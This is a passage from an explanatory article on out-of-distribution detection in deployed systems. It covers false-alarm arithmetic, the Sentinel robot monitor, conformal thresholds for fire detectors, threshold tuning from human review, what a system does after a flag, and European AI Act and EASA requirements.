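Li and colleagues advise developers to decide first whether they want to detect a change in the inputs or classify them correctly despite it. Training with unfamiliar images can make correct classification harder. When the researchers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a set of outside images, it detected most new classes better, but its accuracy on altered pictures of known classes fell by more than 10%. A hospital that buys a new scanner would usually prefer a classifier that still reads the images correctly to one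 that rejects them all.

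## Detectors in working systems: robots, fire cameras and human review

In a working system, someone or something has to respond to every flag. Unfamiliar inputs are usually rare, so most flags are false alarms even when the detector is good. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and its threshold flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones. The table compares a detector with ODIN's headline FPR95 of 4.3% on small images to one with the 64.4% that the best classifier and detector reached on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

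| | FPR95 of 4.3% | FPR95 of 64.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs caught | 96 | 36 |
| Unfamiliar inputs accepted | 4 | 64 |
| False alarms | 495 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 16% | 7% |

At two minutes per flag, reviewers spend about 20 hours on the first detector's flags and about 18 on the second's. They dismiss about five false alarms for each real one with the first detector, and about fourteen with the second. The first misses four unfamiliar inputs, which get an automatic answer that nobody checks, and the second misses 64. The second detector is weaker but still useful, since 531 inputs picked at random would contain only about five unfamiliar ones.

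The reviewers can't tell from their flags alone which detector they have, because a low share of real alarms may mean either that the detector is weak or that few unfamiliar inputs arrived. If only 10 of the 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, even the better detector would raise about 52 false alarms for each real one. The European Union's aviation safety agency warns in a conference paper (EASA, 2026) that people may trust an AI system's outputs too much or too little. A reviewer who has just dismissed fifty flags in a row may well dismiss the next one without looking.

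The same arithmetic applies to text. Lee and colleagues tested conformal detectors on prompts to language models, and one prompt in five was malicious. If a detector caught 80% of the malicious prompts in such a batch and flagged 5% of the harmless ones, 80% of its flags would be correct. If only one prompt in a thousand were malicious, fewer than 2% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

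### A monitor for robots

A robot's monitor checks for trouble many times during each task. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, a task with 50 checks would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that includes a score with a single false-alarm limit for the whole task.

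Sentinel monitors a policy, a neural network that turns camera images into movements. The policy plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. The overlapping parts usually agree when the policy works well, but they may disagree when it is about to fail, for example if it keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

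The score, called STAC, measures this disagreement. The policy can produce different plans for the same situation, so STAC samples many plans each time and computes a statistical distance $D_i$ between the old and new sets over the period they share. It then adds up the distances:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i \le t} D_i$$

The threshold is set from the final scores of successful runs. The score is a running total of distances, which are never negative, so it never falls. If it crosses the threshold during a run, the final score is also above the threshold. The split conformal guarantee for final scores therefore covers every check in the run. For example, with a threshold of 5, a run that adds 0.6 at each new plan triggers the alarm at the ninth plan.

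STAC can't detect a robot that consistently does the wrong thing, such as standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore also uses GPT-4o, a model that accepts text and images, to check whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o receives images of the task so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The robot stops if either part of Sentinel raises an alarm.

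The table gives results for a simulated task, in which two robots close a box, and a real one, in which a robot pushes a chair. The first figure is the share of failed runs caught, and the second is the share of successful runs with a false alarm.

| Monitor | Closing a box | Pushing a chair |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 99% / 6% | 80% / 10% |
| GPT-4o | 77% / 9% | 90% / 0% |
| Sentinel (both) | 100% / 13% | 100% / 10% |

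Some of the simulated boxes had unfamiliar sizes and proportions, and the robots still closed 41% of these. A detector that compared the policy's internal features with those from familiar runs raised an alarm in all of these successful runs, while STAC raised one in only 7%. Stopping the robot whenever an input was unfamiliar would have prevented many successes, which is a practical reason to detect failures instead.

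The guarantee covers false alarms by STAC, but not those by GPT-4o, and it doesn't ensure that the monitor catches failures. In simulated tests where the robots mostly failed in a consistent way, STAC alone caught 44% of failures and the full monitor caught 93%. Agia notes that a guarantee of catching failures would require examples of failed runs.

The chair test was also small, with ten failed and ten successful runs. Catching all ten failures is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 74%. The threshold came from another ten successful runs, and ten runs can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%.

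### Fire alarms that limit misses

The developers of a fire alarm know what it must detect, so they can limit misses instead of false alarms. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, did this with two small public models that draw boxes around fire and smoke in camera images. These models detect known classes, not OOD inputs, but the threshold comes from the same conformal argument.

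In the simplest version, an image's score is the model's confidence in its most certain box. The developer scores $n$ labelled images that contain fire or smoke and sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, where $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$ and $\alpha$ is the limit on misses. With 999 images and a 5% limit, the threshold is the 50th-lowest score. The system raises an alarm for any image that scores at or above the threshold. A new fire image then has at most a 5% chance of scoring below it.

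Without calibration, at a confidence threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of images with fire or smoke, while YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. Sandireddy then split the 4,306 test images at random 200 times, using half for calibration and half for testing. The average miss rate met every target, but the false-alarm rate rose steeply for the strictest target.

| Limit on misses | False alarms, YOLOv8n | False alarms, YOLOv5s |
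|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 6.9% |

A camera that takes one picture a minute takes 1,440 a day, so at these rates YOLOv8n would raise about 33 false alarms a day with the 5% limit and 132 with the 1% limit. The true number could be lower, because many of the test images without fire show things that look like fire. It could be much higher for a camera that faces a foggy hillside, since fog and cloud were among the worst causes of false alarms.

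The strict limit is hard to meet because YOLOv8n drew no box on some images with fire or smoke. These images score 0, so no useful threshold can catch them. The limit also applies to the average miss rate over all images with fire or smoke. At the 5% target, both models missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke, which is often the first sign of a fire. A separate threshold for smoke could correct this if the developer has enough labelled smoke images.

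The method guarantees a maximum miss rate only for the kinds of unfamiliar input that appear in the labelled examples.

Limiting misses can also produce too many false detections to be practical. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a separate threshold for each kind of weather so that a driving camera would miss at most 20% of objects. In fog, rain, snow and sand, this caused 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. In night-time images from another dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects, and meeting the 20% limit caused 43 to 117 false detections per image.

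Taylor and colleagues propose that the developer choose a price, $\lambda$, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability $p$ of showing a real object, dropping it has an expected cost of $\lambda p$ and keeping it has an expected cost of $1-p$. The system should therefore keep the box if

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 9$, the rule keeps every box with a probability of at least 10%. It depends on accurate probabilities, which the detector's raw scores don't provide, so a second model has to estimate them.

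### Thresholds that adjust to reviewers' labels

When people review flagged inputs, they also produce labels. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, use these to limit the miss rate without collecting unfamiliar examples in advance. What they call the false positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the system accepts. High scores mean familiar, and the method has four steps:

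1. Start with a threshold so high that experts review every input.
2. As the threshold falls, send every input at or below it to an expert. Let the classifier answer the others, but have an expert check a random 20% of them.
3. Estimate the miss rate for each possible threshold from the unfamiliar inputs that the experts have found.
4. Add a safety margin, and choose the lowest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%.

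Without the random checks, the experts would never see the inputs that the detector misses. Each unfamiliar input found in a check counts five times because, on average, four others went unchecked. If experts find 970 unfamiliar inputs among the flags and six in the checks, the estimated miss rate is 30/1,000, or 3%. The system can keep its threshold if the margin is at most 2 percentage points.

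The margin shrinks as the experts find more unfamiliar inputs. While they are still reviewing everything, the version used in the experiments is

$$\psi = 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(0.75N) + \ln 5}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of unfamiliar inputs found so far. The system can't accept anything until this margin is below 5 percentage points. The table shows how long that took in simulations.

| Share of inputs that are unfamiliar | Inputs reviewed before the system could accept any |
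|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 |
| 10% | 3,549 |
| 5% | 7,054 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 |

In each row, the experts had seen about 354 unfamiliar inputs. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, as in the example of 10,000 inputs, the experts would first have to review about 35,400 inputs to see that many. At two minutes each, this would take about 1,180 hours.

The random checks also continue for as long as the system runs. With the better detector in that example, experts would review 591 flagged inputs and about 1,880 accepted ones out of every 10,000, so the random checks would take more than three times as long as reviewing the flags. A lower checking rate would save work, but experts would take longer to discover new kinds of misses.

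Vishwakarma and colleagues proved that the miss rate stays within the limit with a chosen probability if the unfamiliar inputs don't change. But the proof requires a larger margin than they used in their experiments. With 1,000 possible thresholds and their 20% failure probability, the proven margin falls below 5 percentage points only after about 16,600 unfamiliar inputs. They derived the smaller margin from simulated coin tosses, and it worked in the experiments but doesn't have the same guarantee.

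### ODIN and a change of unfamiliar images

The method works with any score. Vishwakarma and colleagues tried six, including ODIN with a temperature of 1,000 and a perturbation of 0.0014. The familiar data were CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. In one test, the kinds of unfamiliar images stayed the same throughout. In another, they changed halfway through, after 50,000 inputs, from digits, house numbers and textures to scenes, Tiny ImageNet and the other CIFAR dataset.

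The researchers plotted ODIN's miss rate over time but gave no final figures. Earlier measurements suggest how many inputs it might have to flag to keep misses to 5%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured an equal-error rate of 18.5% for ODIN on SVHN, so reducing misses to 5% there would raise the false-alarm rate above 18.5%. Feedback can be used to find the right threshold, but it doesn't improve how well the score separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs.

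The change at 50,000 inputs is a problem for any score because old examples dominate the estimated miss rate. Suppose the experts have seen 10,000 unfamiliar inputs of the old kind, with a miss rate of 3%, and then 1,000 of a new kind, with a miss rate of 20%. The combined estimate is (300 + 200)/11,000, or 4.5%, which is still below the limit even though the system misses one in five of the new inputs.

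Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore calculate the miss rate from only the most recent unfamiliar inputs. With a window of 1,000, the estimate in this example would be 20%. With a smaller window, the system detects changes sooner, but the safety margin stays wide, so it flags more familiar inputs than necessary. In tests with the nearest-neighbour score and with simulated scores, the miss rate still exceeded 5% for a time after the change.

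When a more cautious version detects a change, it discards the old examples and sends every input to the experts until it has enough new ones. This stops the misses at once, but the experts' workload suddenly returns to its initial level. An organisation that had reduced its staff after the first period would not have enough reviewers.

A change in the familiar inputs may cause more flags, but the miss rate stays within the limit as long as the unfamiliar inputs remain the same. Split conformal detection has its own limit, which only a change in the familiar inputs can break.

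### Learning a better score from reviews

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses the experts' labels to retrain the score as well as move the threshold. Starting from the energy score, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, retraining eventually increased the share of familiar images accepted by over 40% while misses stayed below 5%. However, the retrained score can become too specialised. When the unfamiliar images changed from scenes to CIFAR-100, the miss rate at first rose further above the limit than it did when only the threshold adjusted. Both methods assume that the experts' labels are correct.

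A hospital may be able to review only a fixed share of its images. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, limited reviews to 5% of inputs, chosen from those that scored near the estimated boundary between familiar and unfamiliar. Their system stores the features of each reviewed image, then raises the scores of new images that resemble confirmed familiar ones and lowers the scores of those that resemble confirmed unfamiliar ones.

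Across four medical image collections, this lowered the average FPR95 from 72.6% to 60.3%, but the improvement varied widely. FPR95 fell from 51.3% to 22.4% on colorectal tissue, but only from 78.1% to 77.2% on breast tissue. Choosing the reviewed images at random gave an average of 62.5% and did better on colorectal tissue, at 17.9%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having reviewed examples, not from choosing them carefully. The labels in these tests came from the datasets, so the results don't include mistakes or delays by physicians.

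Some detectors adapt without human labels by storing the inputs they score as most unfamiliar and comparing later inputs with this collection. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that if familiar inputs enter the collection by mistake, similar ones look more unfamiliar and are more likely to enter as well. Beyond a critical rate of such mistakes, the detector can deteriorate suddenly. The paper proposes judging new entries by evidence that doesn't depend on the collection.

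### What to do after a flag

Reviewing an input later is suitable for an archive of scans but not for a moving vehicle. The table compares four possible actions.

| Action | What it requires | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A safe way to stop, and someone to restart the system | An interrupted task |
| Hand over to a person | A qualified person who is available in time | That person's attention |
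| Use a simpler system | A backup that doesn't share the same weakness | Slower or more limited service |
| Log the input | Storage, and staff to examine the records later | A little review time |

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a robot pushing a chair can usually stop safely. Sentinel took an average of 9.6 seconds to detect a failure in the chair test, which may be soon enough for a slow robot but not for one about to knock something over. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond when the researchers ran the tests in 2024, so they relied on STAC for urgent cases.

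Whether a system can practically hand flagged inputs to a person depends on how fast inputs arrive. If 10,000 inputs arrive over a week, one person can review the better detector's 591 flags in about half of a working week. If they arrive at one per second, the same flags come within three hours, and the system needs at least seven reviewers at once. A driver who takes over a car also needs time to understand the situation, so the detector has to raise the alarm well before the danger.

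A simpler backup system can respond immediately. A car might slow down and rely on radar, but a backup that uses the same faulty camera as the classifier may fail with it. Logging an input doesn't protect anyone from a wrong answer to it, but it supplies examples for setting later thresholds.

A system can combine these actions by using several thresholds. With conformal p-values, it could log inputs at 0.05, ask a person at 0.01 and stop at 0.001. Among 10,000 familiar inputs, it would log about 500, send about 100 of those to a person as well, and stop for about 10. Even ten stops might be too many if the system processes 10,000 inputs every few minutes.

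The detector's computing time delays all of these actions. ODIN runs the classifier twice and computes a gradient, which takes roughly as much computation as another run, so it takes about three times as long as MSP. If one run takes 20 milliseconds, ODIN takes about 60, while a camera recording 30 frames per second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds. The gradient also requires extra memory, and some chips and software designed only for running trained networks can't compute it.

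Setting the perturbation to zero removes this extra computation. Huang and colleagues found no benefit from the perturbation on large images, so a developer working with such images should first test ODIN without it.

### European rules for inputs outside the intended range

The European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in medicine and employment. Article 15 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

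The article doesn't mention OOD detection or set a maximum miss rate. A detector with a fallback could help a developer meet the requirement, but a low FPR95 on a benchmark would not be enough to show compliance. Under the article, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

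For detectors that continue to learn, one rule requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs through a feedback loop. A detector could create such a loop by adding its own unverified flags to its reference collection.

Aviation guidance is more specific about the conditions a system is designed for. EASA's conference paper calls for evidence that an AI system works safely within those conditions, which it calls the declared operational domain. It suggests that authorities ask where the boundaries of that domain lie, what the system should not be used for, whether testing covered abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

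A declared operational domain differs from a training distribution. If a landing system is approved only for daylight and good visibility, a clock and a visibility sensor can check those limits without an OOD detector. A detector is more useful for conditions those limits don't describe, such as unusual runway markings. In the report *CoDANN II*, EASA and the company Daedalean include OOD detection in the safety assessment of neural networks and discuss it alongside runtime monitoring for a system that looks for other aircraft.

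Showing that a system works throughout its domain is difficult. According to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) of the German Aerospace Center, EASA's guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage, with no critical gaps. Stefani and colleagues point out that existing methods work poorly when the domain has many parameters. Ten parameters with only five values each give almost 10 million combinations.

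EASA also says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person needs training, clear responsibility, suitable alerts, and a way to override the system and recover from a problem. Authorities should ask whether the person can realistically do what is expected in both normal and abnormal conditions. For an OOD detector, that includes asking whether the person can keep up with the false alarms and still recognise a real alarm.

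These expectations are not yet detailed binding rules. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning gives developers objectives to guide their work, but EASA states in it that the guidance is neither definitive nor detailed. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the AI Act, and in June 2026 it published a proposed third version of the concept paper.
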